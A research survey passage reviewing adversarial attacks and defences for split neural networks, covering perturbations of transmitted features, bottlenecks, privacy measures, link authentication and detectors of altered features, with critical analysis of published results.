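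This method removes the main obstacle to a joint guarantee from two organisations that each hold half of a network. The server would find R_z by voting, which works for a tail of any depth, and the head's owner would calculate L.

The tail also has to stay accurate on noisy features. Okada and Nishio added noise to the transmitted features to protect privacy, and accuracy fell severely until they trained their correction module on the device. They did not take a vote over noisy copies, so their experiment gave no guarantee against adversarial examples. A server could instead use its own tail and the features it had already received to train a feature denoiser. A party with only the tail could then build the whole defence against small feature changes.

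### What each version protects

| | Noise on the image | Noise on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Anyone who can submit image files and read the answers | Whoever runs the tail |
| Features sent for 1,000 copies | 3.2 GB | 3.2 MB |
| Altered images | Guarantee up to R | Guarantee up to R_z / L, if the head's owner supplies L |
| Features altered in transit | No guarantee | Guarantee up to R_z |
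| Compromised device | No guarantee | Guarantee only for feature changes shorter than R_z |

The last two guarantees in the right-hand column are weaker than they look, because an attacker who alters the features directly has no reason to keep the changes small. A compromised device could send the features of a completely different image.

If an attacker takes one camera apart to fool others of the same model, both guarantees still hold for the others, because they or their server add fresh noise. But the radius is probably far too small to cover the head-only attack.

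No published work appears to have tested either version with the head and tail on separate machines. Zeng and colleagues, and Zhong and Tandon, split their networks only to choose where to add the noise, so their results don't account for the overhead of communicating between machines or cover a tail that its owner can't retrain.

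## Compressing or obscuring the features that are sent

Many split systems change their features before sending them, for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples. A bottleneck shrinks the features to save bandwidth, and privacy measures make it harder to reconstruct the input image from them. Some researchers say bottlenecks also make networks more robust, and privacy measures are easy to mistake for defences against adversarial examples.

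### Small changes to features in transit

In *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues consider an attacker on the link between the device and the server. The attacker intercepts the features z, adds a perturbation δ of bounded size chosen to make tail(z + δ) wrong, and forwards the result. This attacker doesn't need the head, because the gradient of the loss with respect to z depends only on the tail.

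They ran ten attacks against VGG16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each with and without a bottleneck, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded against ResNet-152: PGD, which used full knowledge of the network, and Square Attack, which used only its output scores.

| Where the attacker adds the perturbation | PGD, budget 0.003 | Square Attack, 0.003 | PGD, budget 0.015 | Square Attack, 0.015 |
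|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 88.1% | 36.4% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| Features after the first block | 65.5% | 14.7% | 99.1% | 68.8% |
| Features after the third block | 43.1% | 3.7% | 98.5% | 21.9% |
| Features after the last block | 1.6% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

In an image, a budget of 0.003 is less than one of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.015 is just under four. At the larger budget, less than half the common 8/255, splitting after the first or third block gave almost no protection against PGD. Splitting after the last block protected well, but the device then has to run the whole network except an averaging step and the final classification layer.

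A tail this short can do little to amplify a change. ResNet-152's last block outputs 2,048 types of feature, which the network averages over the image and multiplies by weights to score each class. If the weights for two classes differ by 0.04 on average, changing every feature by 0.003 can shift one class's lead over the other by at most 2,048 × 0.04 × 0.003 ≈ 0.25 points, too little to overturn a lead of several points.

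### The assumption of equal distortion

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues also derive the effect of depth from information theory. They judge features by their mutual information with the label, which is the number of bits the features reveal about the correct class. They define distortion as the information about the label that is lost between the image and the features. Their theorem states that if an attack on the image and an attack on the features cause the same distortion, the features keep at least as much information about the label under the attack on the features. Applied to successive layers, the theorem gives a trade-off in which a later split is more robust but leaves the device with more work.

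Suppose an image carries 9 bits of information about its label, and altering the image lowers this to 8. If attacking the image and attacking the features directly each have a distortion of 2 bits, the first leaves 6 bits in the features and the second leaves 7. The attack on the image does more damage because the definition of distortion excludes the bit lost from the image itself.

A perturbation too small to notice presumably destroys no such bits, since a person can still recognise the picture. Both attacks then leave 7 bits, and the features have no advantage under the theorem.

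The team checked the theory on a small MNIST network, using five methods to estimate mutual information. All five estimates were at least as high for the attacked features as for the attacked images, but two methods gave values above the maximum possible for ten classes, so the trend is more informative than the exact values.

### Features have no natural scale

The experiments differed from the theorem in using the same numerical budget for both attacks, regardless of how much information was lost. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.003 has a clear meaning in an image. But features have no fixed range, as the paper acknowledges, so the same change could be large for one network and negligible for another.

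In the stop-sign example, suppose the tail compares z₁, which is 0.6, with a threshold of 0.45. An attacker who can change features by 0.2 will succeed. If the head multiplies its output by ten and the tail uses a threshold of 4.5, the network gives the same answer for every image, but z₁ is now 6 and the attacker would have to lower it by more than 1.5. A test that kept the attacker's budget at 0.2 would show a large gain in robustness, even though only the units had changed.

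One remedy would be to measure each change relative to how much that feature normally varies. Another would be to allow the feature attacker at least the changes that an altered image can cause. Attacking the features would then be at least as effective as attacking the image, because the attacker could send head(x + δ), the features of the most damaging altered image. The finding that features are more robust than images therefore depends on a budget that rules out such changes.

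### Narrower bottlenecks

The paper's other trade-off concerns the size of the features. It gives the information that survives an attack as

I(Y; z_attacked) = I*(Y; z) − O(|Z| · |Y| / √n),

where I* is the information that ideal features would carry, |Z| is the number of distinct patterns the features can take, |Y| is the number of classes and n is the number of training examples. Narrowing the bottleneck shrinks the second term, which should help. If the bottleneck becomes too narrow, though, the features can no longer carry what the tail needs, and the first term falls too.

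The formula is better read as an intuition than as a prediction. The second term comes from a result about estimating information from random samples, and the proof assumes an attacker can cause an error of that size. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, the term is about 0.88 × |Z|, leaving aside an unspecified constant. A label carries at most about 10 bits, so the formula is of no practical use once the features can take more than about a dozen patterns, and even a very narrow bottleneck allows far more than that.

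In the experiment, adding a 12-channel bottleneck to ResNet-152 lowered its accuracy only from 78.31% to 77.47%, and attacks on the features succeeded less often. Narrowing the bottleneck to 3 channels reduced accuracy to 70.01%, and all but one of the attacks succeeded more often. The success rate of the remaining attack fell from 79.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers did not count as a real improvement because results varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. The benefit of the 12-channel bottleneck is also uncertain, since a newly trained bottleneck may produce features on a different scale.

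A separate comparison of six compression methods left out gradient attacks because the team was reasonably concerned that some of the methods might mask gradients. It used only Square Attack and Triangle Attack, which were among the least effective against features in the team's own tests. Both search a restricted set of perturbations, so their failure against bottlenecks is weak evidence that bottlenecks would resist a stronger attacker. Gradient masking also matters less when an attacker alters features on the link than when they alter the camera input, because features on the link have already been rounded by the device and the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the rounding.

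### Replacing the features altogether

An attacker on the link has no obvious reason to keep the changes small. Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, study one who replaces the features and knows nothing about the network, the split point or the images. The attacker records features as they pass and trains a variational autoencoder on them. This is a pair of networks, one that compresses data into a short code and one that rebuilds the data from it. The attacker then mixes the code of the current features with a randomly drawn one:

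new code = (1 − ν) · current code + ν · random code.

The second network turns the new code into features, which the attacker sends to the server. The strength ν runs from 0 to 1.

Most of the damage at the shallowest split tested came from poor reconstruction. At ν = 0 the attacker mixes in nothing and only compresses and rebuilds the real features, yet this already caused errors at that split on 83.33% of inputs for AlexNet, 76.89% for VGG19 and 97.12% for MobileNet. At ν = 1 nothing of the original remains, and VGG19 was wrong 98.78% of the time, close to the 99% expected by chance with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

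Yousefi and Debroy report that deeper splits are easier to attack, the opposite of the result for small changes. They argue that deeper features carry more meaning, so the autoencoder can produce more convincing fakes, and that the server then gives wrong answers with higher confidence. The two results are compatible because a tail with few layers may give the same answer after a tiny change to its input, but it can't reject a plausible set of features for a different object. A late split might therefore help against an attacker who has to keep changes small to escape detection, but it doesn't protect a link on which the attacker can send anything.

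### Bottlenecks and altered images

A bottleneck might also help when the attacker alters the image, because it forces the head to discard information, perhaps including the perturbation. Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, compared ordinary networks with two kinds of bottleneck:

- The shallow version replaces about the first 1% of the network's parameters with a small encoder and decoder.
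- The deep version puts the bottleneck just before the final layer and trains the whole network with labels.

On CIFAR-10, the deep version needs about 32 bits per image, compared with about 580 for the shallow one. But a device would have to run almost the whole network to use the deep version, so only the shallow one suits a weak device.

The table gives ResNet-50's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches over many steps for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

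| Attack on the image | How it changes the image | No bottleneck | Shallow bottleneck | Deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step, using the full budget | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| C&W | Smallest change that works | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| EAD | Small change, concentrated in fewer pixels | 85.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| JSMA | Large changes to the most influential pixels | 85.1 | 19.6 | 16.1 |

The reported loss of 88.9 points doesn't fit the rest of the paper, which gives the networks' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 85.25%, with a spread of 1.40 points. A network can't lose more accuracy than it had, so either the ordinary ResNet-50 was more accurate than the average suggests, or there is an error somewhere.

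Without a bottleneck, C&W does more damage than FGSM, as expected, since C&W is iterative and FGSM takes a single step. With a bottleneck, FGSM does about six times as much damage as C&W. Furutanpey and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks make networks considerably more robust, but a single-step attack outperforming an iterative one is a warning sign of gradient masking.

C&W's failure is suspicious for another reason. The attack balances the size of the change against the loss, with no fixed limit on its size, so with enough weight on the loss it should fool the network on almost every image. When it fails on most of them, the search most likely got stuck or the weight was too low.

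### Masked gradients or undone perturbations

There is direct evidence that this type of bottleneck masks gradients. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, tested networks trained to keep information about the label while discarding information about the image:

minimise β · I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z),

where X is the image, Z the features, Y the label, and β sets how strongly to compress. Earlier research had found such networks more robust than adversarially trained ones.

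On MNIST, some of these networks kept more than 10% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image solid grey, which should leave the network guessing among ten digits. At a budget of 0.2, PGD reduced accuracy to zero when given enough random starting points. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used stronger attacks with several losses and many restarts, at a budget of 8/255. The best bottleneck network kept 15.8% accuracy, while networks without a bottleneck fell to zero. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers could not tell whether bottlenecks helped.

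They also plotted the loss around one image for the best network and found large flat areas, where the gradient is of little use to an attack. Similar flat areas could have hindered C&W in the experiments by Furutanpey and colleagues.

A second explanation is that the bottleneck undoes C&W's perturbations after the attack has finished. Some bottlenecks add random noise to the features each time the network runs. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.2 and the noise shifts this lead with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise alone will then cause an error about 2.3% of the time, and the chance of at least one error over 100 attack steps is about 90%. C&W typically keeps the smallest change that has produced a wrong answer so far, so it would record a success, even though the network would classify the same image correctly about 98% of the time with fresh noise.

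This explanation fits the pattern in the table well. C&W and EAD use the smallest change they can find, and JSMA normally stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so all three end up close to the boundary between classes. FGSM always uses its full perturbation budget and may go well past that boundary. The size of the change can't fully explain the pattern, because JSMA's total change was larger than FGSM's on average, yet it did less than half as much damage to the bottleneck networks.

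Both effects may be present. To separate them, an attacker could average the gradient over many noise draws and require the wrong class to lead by a clear margin. If the attack then succeeded, noise was the main problem. If it still failed, more restarts and other loss functions could reveal masking. Either way, the accuracy drops of about 7 points are not good measures of robustness. FGSM's result is a safer guide, and it shows that the shallow-bottleneck network can lose at least 42.9 points, or about half its accuracy, at the budget used, which the paper doesn't state.

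### Why less information is not the same as more stability

Discarding information about the image makes a network robust only if the remaining information is hard to change. In the stop-sign example, the device could compute the answer itself and send a single bit, the narrowest useful bottleneck, with 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for anything else. But if the answer depends on z₁, lowering x₁ from 0.2 to 0.1 still flips the bit.

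Korshunova and colleagues found something similar in a small experiment with two inputs. The sign of the first input always gave the right label, and its value was usually far from zero, so an attacker would usually need a large change to flip the sign. The second input was always within 1 of zero and had the right sign only 90% of the time. The ideal compressed network would use only the first input, but the trained one used both, and changing the second by 1 was enough to make it give the wrong label.

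Bottlenecks can create a new weakness. Furutanpey and colleagues altered images so that the encoder would treat them like a handwritten 1, and the attack worked better on networks with a deep bottleneck. With the bottleneck, ResNet-18 labelled 1,802 of the 10,000 MNIST test images as 1, compared with 927 without it. ResNet-101 labelled 1,641 as 1 with the bottleneck and 448 without it. The test set contains about 1,100 real 1s, so the attack was far from giving complete control, but an attacker needs only the encoder to attempt it, and in a split system the encoder is on the device.

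One advantage of the shallow bottleneck is that a defender can train it without the tail. Its encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the original head's features, which requires only the head and some unlabelled images. The server must then run the decoder before its own layers, and the defender still needs the network's final outputs to choose how far to compress without losing accuracy.

### Measures that hide the image from the server

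Privacy measures aim to stop the server from reconstructing the user's input. This is a realistic concern, since *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes an attack that learns to turn features back into images using fewer than 4,096 examples and without access to the head's parameters.

The simplest measure is to add random noise to the features. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) tested this on MNIST alongside NoPeek, an earlier method that trains the model so that its features depend less on the image. Noise of scale 1.0 destroyed the reconstructions. With NoPeek, the reconstructed digits stayed readable but lost individual details such as their slant.

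*Reimagining Mutual Information for Defense against Data Leakage in Collaborative Inference* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes InfoScissors, a defence for U-shaped systems, where the device also runs the last layers. The device trains a second network to rebuild the image from the features and trains the head to make that network fail. Accuracy fell by less than 3%, even when the head had only one convolutional layer. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) removes the coarse content of the image before it reaches the head, because the remaining fine detail is harder for people to interpret.

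*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PriPert, a defence for language models that runs on the user's device and treats the server's half of the model as a black box.

| Measure | What it optimises or changes | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Adds random values to the features of a finished network | The head's output |
| NoPeek | Trains for correct answers and low statistical dependence between image and features | The head, with gradients from the tail during training |
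| InfoScissors | Trains for correct answers, poor reconstruction of the image, and little information about the label in the server's output | Joint training of all the layers |
| InfoDecom | Removes coarse image content, trains for correct answers and similar features for different images, then adds calibrated noise | Joint training of both halves |
| PriPert | Picks the limited change to the features that most disrupts reconstruction | The head only |

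### Why a hidden image can still fool the network

Like encryption, all of these measures try to preserve the network's answer, which for an altered image is the wrong one.

Suppose the tail of the stop-sign network reads z₁ with a threshold of 0.45, and the device adds Laplace noise (the kind Titcombe and colleagues used) of scale 0.05. The original image has a z₁ of 0.6, which the noise pushes below the threshold about 2.5% of the time. The altered image has a z₁ of 0.3, which the noise lifts above the threshold about 2.5% of the time. The network therefore recognises the sign in about 97.5% of cases without an attack and about 2.5% with one, while the server never learns the exact value of z₁.

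Titcombe and colleagues suggest that a formal version of their noise, based on differential privacy, might also help against other attacks. Randomised smoothing uses noise in this way, but its guarantee comes from a vote over many noisy copies, whereas the device here sends only one.

Like the bottlenecks that Korshunova and colleagues tested, InfoDecom is designed to keep information about the label and discard information about the image. It may not share their supposed robustness, and some of its steps might make attacks easier. Removing coarse content leaves the network dependent on fine detail, where a small perturbation is large compared with the original signal. InfoDecom also trains the head to bring the features of different images closer together. Unless the head becomes less sensitive to small changes too, an attacker has less distance to cover between classes. Deng and colleagues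 measured only accuracy and reconstruction error, so these effects remain untested.

PriPert makes the difference between the two problems especially clear. It solves nearly the reverse of an adversarial attacker's problem:

maximise the error in the reconstructed input, subject to a limit on the change to the features.

PriPert sets selected features to zero. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested it against a server that had full access to the model and searched for an input matching the features it received. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 92.92% of the words and word fragments in the server's reconstruction were correct when the device zeroed the smallest half of the features, compared with 37.26% when it zeroed the half PriPert selected. Random noise barely hindered the server until the noise was strong enough to ruin the model's answers as well.

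PriPert needs only the head, but it protects privacy rather than guarding against tampering, so the server will still answer a tampered prompt. Like any defence with access only to the head, PriPert can't identify which features the tail relies on. It limits the number of features it changes and depends on the tail still producing a good answer. As the share of zeroed features rose from 10% to 50%, the average quality of Qwen3-0.6B's answers, as judged by another language model, fell from 3.22 to 2.92 out of 4.

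Obscuring the features could hinder one kind of adversarial attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on recorded features. Noise would make the recordings less accurate, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can average the results. Averaging 100 recordings reduces independent random noise to a tenth. NoPeek and InfoScissors add no noise to the features, and the surrogate only has to imitate the features that the real tail uses, whether or not they resemble the image.

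The choice of split point also affects privacy and robustness differently. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* finds that reconstructing images becomes much harder in a transition region, where the features change from describing visual detail to supporting the final decision. This challenges the common belief that deeper features are always harder to turn back into images. A designer who splits the network there for privacy still has to consider an attacker who extracts the head, because a deeper head gives the attacker more control over which wrong answer the network produces.

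## Detecting altered features at the server

A server that holds only the tail can't clean the image or retrain the head, but it can check the features it receives before using them. It can run a detector D that gives the features z a score, and refuse them if D(z) is above a threshold τ. Instead of refusing, it could respond less drastically, for example by asking for another picture. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also flags more clean requests.

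A detector of this kind needs examples of normal features, which the server receives anyway. It doesn't need the head's parameters, and some detectors don't use the tail either.

### Authenticating the link

If the attacker sits between the device and the server, cryptography works better than a detector. In authenticated encryption, the device and the server share a secret key. The device encrypts the features and uses the key to compute a tag, a short code that depends on every bit of the message. The server recomputes the tag and discards the message if the result differs from the tag it received. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag, and a 128-bit tag has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Each message also needs a counter so that the server can reject old features resent with their valid tag.

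*AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025) assumes an unprotected link, partly on the grounds that encryption is too demanding for small devices. That reason is not very convincing for a device that runs part of a neural network. The ResNet-50 head in the earlier examples does roughly 250 multiplications for every byte it outputs, while ciphers designed for small processors typically need tens of operations per byte. NIST standardised one such cipher, Ascon-AEAD128, in August 2025. Its authentication tag adds 16 bytes to a 3.2 MB message.

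The tag proves only that the message came from a holder of the key and that nobody changed it on the way. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign, the camera computes features from the altered scene and tags them as usual.

| Where the attacker acts | What the tag check finds | What a detector might find |
|---|---|---|
| On the link, without the key | Any change | Nothing that the tag check would miss |
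| On the image, before the head | Nothing | Features unlike those of ordinary images |
| Inside the device, with use of the key | Nothing | Implausible features, but not the real features of a different picture |

The last entry describes a case that no detector can detect from the features alone. If a compromised camera sends the features of yesterday's empty street, those features are clean, and the server would have to compare them with something else, such as data from a second camera. Keeping the key in protected hardware doesn't help unless the head runs there too, because software on the device could submit altered features to be tagged.

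### Wrong answers with high confidence

In *AdVAR-DNN*, the attacker uses the autoencoder method described earlier to replace features in transit over an unprotected link with artificial ones. At full strength, the attack lowered AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78% to 3% or less, and MobileNet's from 69% to 1% or less. VGG19's accuracy fell from 82% to 1% or less at three of the four split points tested, but only to 42% at the other.

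The simplest detector would flag low-confidence predictions. It would have failed at VGG19's deepest split point, where the network's average confidence under attack was about 99%. MobileNet's confidence was much lower, so its errors would have been easier to notice. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the attack has little or no chance of being detected, but they inferred this from the network's confidence and did not test a detector that examines the features.

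### Scoring features with an autoencoder

Two of the three researchers later built such a detector. Yousefi and Debroy train a variational autoencoder on normal features, so that it learns to compress and rebuild them accurately. Features that differ from the training data should come out less accurate. If z_r is the rebuilt version of z, the detector computes four scores:

- the reconstruction error, ‖z − z_r‖²;
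- the latent shift, which measures how far the compressed code lies from the codes of normal features;
- the median of the differences |z − z_r| over all the features;
- the typical spread of those differences around their median.

The last two scores help the detector distinguish noise from an attack. Yousefi and Debroy model interference that comes in bursts and greatly changes a few features. Suppose five differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and a burst raises the last to 9. The mean jumps from 0.2 to 1.94, while the median stays at 0.2. An attack that replaces all the features is more likely to move the median as well.

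A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data and flags any combination of scores that falls outside it. The defender needs no labels, examples of attacks or parameters from either half of the network. They do need to know roughly how the noise behaves and to collect normal features during a period without attacks. If an attacker is already active during that period, the detector may learn to treat the attack as normal.

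The results use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked sample scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Yousefi and Debroy give a figure of up to 90% in summarising their results, but the values in their tables range from 46.5% to 100%. The table below gives some of these values for an attack at 0.8 of full strength.

| Network and split point | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
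|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 91.6% | 95.3% | 70.5% |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 81.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 83.8% | 81.9% | 61.9% |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 91.4% |

The detector fails when strong noise hides the attack or when the artificial features closely resemble real ones. For AlexNet and VGG19, this resemblance increases at deeper splits. Under severe noise, the detector's AUROC for VGG19 was 99.4% at layer 18 but 55.5% at layer 20. The classifier tolerates noise much better than the detector, losing only 0.57 percentage points of accuracy under severe noise at layer 20.

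An authenticated link would remove much of this difficulty. Interference that changes even one bit would also make the tag check fail, so the device would resend the features and the server would receive exactly what the device computed. Noise from the camera's sensor or a faulty chip would remain. But the link would also prevent the attack used in these tests, and nobody seems to have measured how well the detector finds altered images.

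The detector also has to match the split point. Yousefi and Debroy train a separate autoencoder for each network and layer, so a system that switches between split points would need several. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) note in *GraphRectify* that a detector that reads internal features may also stop working when the owner replaces the whole classifier. They reuse most of the old detector and train an adapter for the new network's features.

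Checking one sample took between 6.5 and 47 milliseconds on a server with a graphics card. The slowest cases were shallow splits with large features. At 47 milliseconds, the server could check about 21 frames a second, too few for one camera that sends 30.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of clean requests. Out of a million requests:

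- 1,000 are attacks, and the detector flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are clean, and the detector flags 49,950 of them.

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms (1.8%) are real. For at least half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of clean requests.

The false-alarm rate can change sharply with conditions. Before adding the two noise scores to their detector, Yousefi and Debroy tested it with and without noise. It caught about 95% of attacks in both cases, but the share of clean samples it flagged rose from 0.4% without noise to 30.1% with it. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, about 19% of the detector's alarms would be real without noise and about 0.3% with it.

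Test sets tend to hide this problem because so many of their samples are attacked. Yousefi and Debroy describe a test set in which 30% of the samples were attacked. With that mix, 89% of the alarms from the detector in the worked example would be correct. But some of their reported scores are possible only if more than half the samples were attacked, which would make the alarms look even more reliable.

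The server can do better if an attack lasts for several frames. If errors were independent between frames, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms from 5% to 0.25% and detection from 90% to 81%, and about 24% of alarms would be real. But consecutive frames of the same scene look alike, so a detector that wrongly flags one will often flag the next, and the improvement would be smaller.

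The harm from false alarms depends on how the server responds to them. If it wrongly flags 5% of requests, asking for a second picture each time adds about 5% to the traffic, but ignoring 5% of a car's camera images could be more dangerous than the attacks.

### Telling attacks from faulty hardware

In *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to decide whether an attack or a hardware fault corrupted the features. They assume that the corruption has already been detected. The classifier reached 93.91% accuracy, but this figure does not measure how well it tells clean features from attacked ones. It has no "clean" category, so it would label every normal request as one kind of corruption or the other.

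The attacker in their experiment knows the head and can submit images to see the final label. At each step, the attacker changes the image in the direction that increases ‖head(x)‖, the overall size of the features, and checks whether the label has changed. To imitate hardware faults, the researchers flipped bits in the head's output. They tested a ResNet-50 with five different bottlenecks. The best result was 93.91% and the others ranged from 75.91% to 90.12%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The results showed no clear relation to the bottleneck's width.

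All the data came from 50 images. Each went through 300 attack steps, which produced 15,000 sets of attacked features, many presumably very similar. Esposito and colleagues removed some of the redundancy but don't say whether they kept all the features from one image together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier may have been tested on near-copies of its training examples.

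The attack does not account for the classifier. It only enlarges the features until the label changes, and the published procedure sets no fixed limit on the total change to the image. An attacker who knew about the classifier could try to make the features look like a hardware fault, but the experiment doesn't show how hard that would be.

The responses that Esposito and colleagues propose also don't fit the attack they simulated. If the classifier detects an attack, they suggest encrypting the wireless channel and running a small network on the device in the meantime. But their attacker alters the image before it reaches the head, so the harmful features would still reach the server through an encrypted channel. If the classifier labels the features as faulty, they suggest running the whole network in the cloud. This wouldn't stop an attacker who had disguised the features as faulty, because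 the whole network gives the same wrong answer for the altered image as the split one.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors for whole networks have often failed against attackers who take them into account. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors and evaded all of them. Their attacks searched for an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

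One of the ten detectors is close to what a server would use in split inference. It takes the features after the first block of a ResNet as input, and it detected 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack that ignored the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. An attack designed to evade the detector succeeded every time. It had to change the images 34% more than it would have without the detector, but the changes were still invisible.

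Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One worked on MNIST because attacks changed the border pixels, which are almost always black in that dataset, but it failed on CIFAR-10. Another flagged images whose features looked improbable for their class, but on CIFAR-10 the altered image looked more probable than the original 80% of the time.

A server can keep its detector secret, and Yousefi and Debroy assume that the attacker can neither see nor query it. Secrecy may not help much, because an attacker can train a copy. When Carlini and Wagner trained two versions of the feature-reading detector on separate halves of MNIST, 84% of the images that evaded one also evaded the other. Stronger attacks raised this to 98%.

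The closest precedent for an autoencoder detector is *MagNet* (2017), which reconstructs the image instead of the features and flags images with a large reconstruction error. It was designed for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the autoencoders' parameters. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defeated it under those conditions by training 32 other autoencoders and searching for images that got past all of them. At least 99% of these images also got past the defender's autoencoders and made the classifier give the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

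An attacker who has extracted the head from a camera could do the same with features by running ordinary images through the head, training an autoencoder on the results, and adding the autoencoder's score to the head-only attack as a penalty. The two goals partly conflict, because the attack pushes the features far from their original values while the penalty keeps them close to normal ones. Meeting both would require features that resemble those of a different ordinary image, which may be difficult with a shallow head. A detector might therefore make the attack harder even if the attacker knows about it, but there appears to be no published test of this.

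### Why detection is not much easier than classification

It might seem easier to notice that something is wrong than to find the right answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a system either answers correctly or raises an alarm for every change up to size ε. It can then be turned into a classifier that always answers correctly for changes up to ε/2:

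1. If the system accepts the altered input, use its answer.
2. If it raises an alarm, search within ε/2 of the altered input for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that.

The search always succeeds, because the original input is within ε/2 of the perturbed one and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system must classify it correctly. The search would take far too long in practice, but the result is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr found that the reported performance of 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Most had not been tested against attacks designed to evade them.

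The proof holds for any measure of distance, so it also covers a tail and detector when the changes to the features are small. It doesn't apply to an attacker who replaces the features altogether, because the size of the change then has no limit ε.

Recent results are better but still weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four standard detectors directly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean images. Between 97% and 100% of the successful adversarial examples went undetected. Their method adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an answer if the verifier assigns it too low a probability. This reduced the undetected share to between 51% and 57%, compared with 99.8% when the verifier was not trained on such images.

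The improvement didn't carry over reliably to an attack that limited the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. About 95% of the examples from this attack got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% did on STL-10, another set of photographs.

Training the verifier requires both the images and gradients through the complete classifier, so a server with only the tail would need the device's help, as in joint adversarial training. The server could train a second tail as a verifier without help, but only against small changes to the features.
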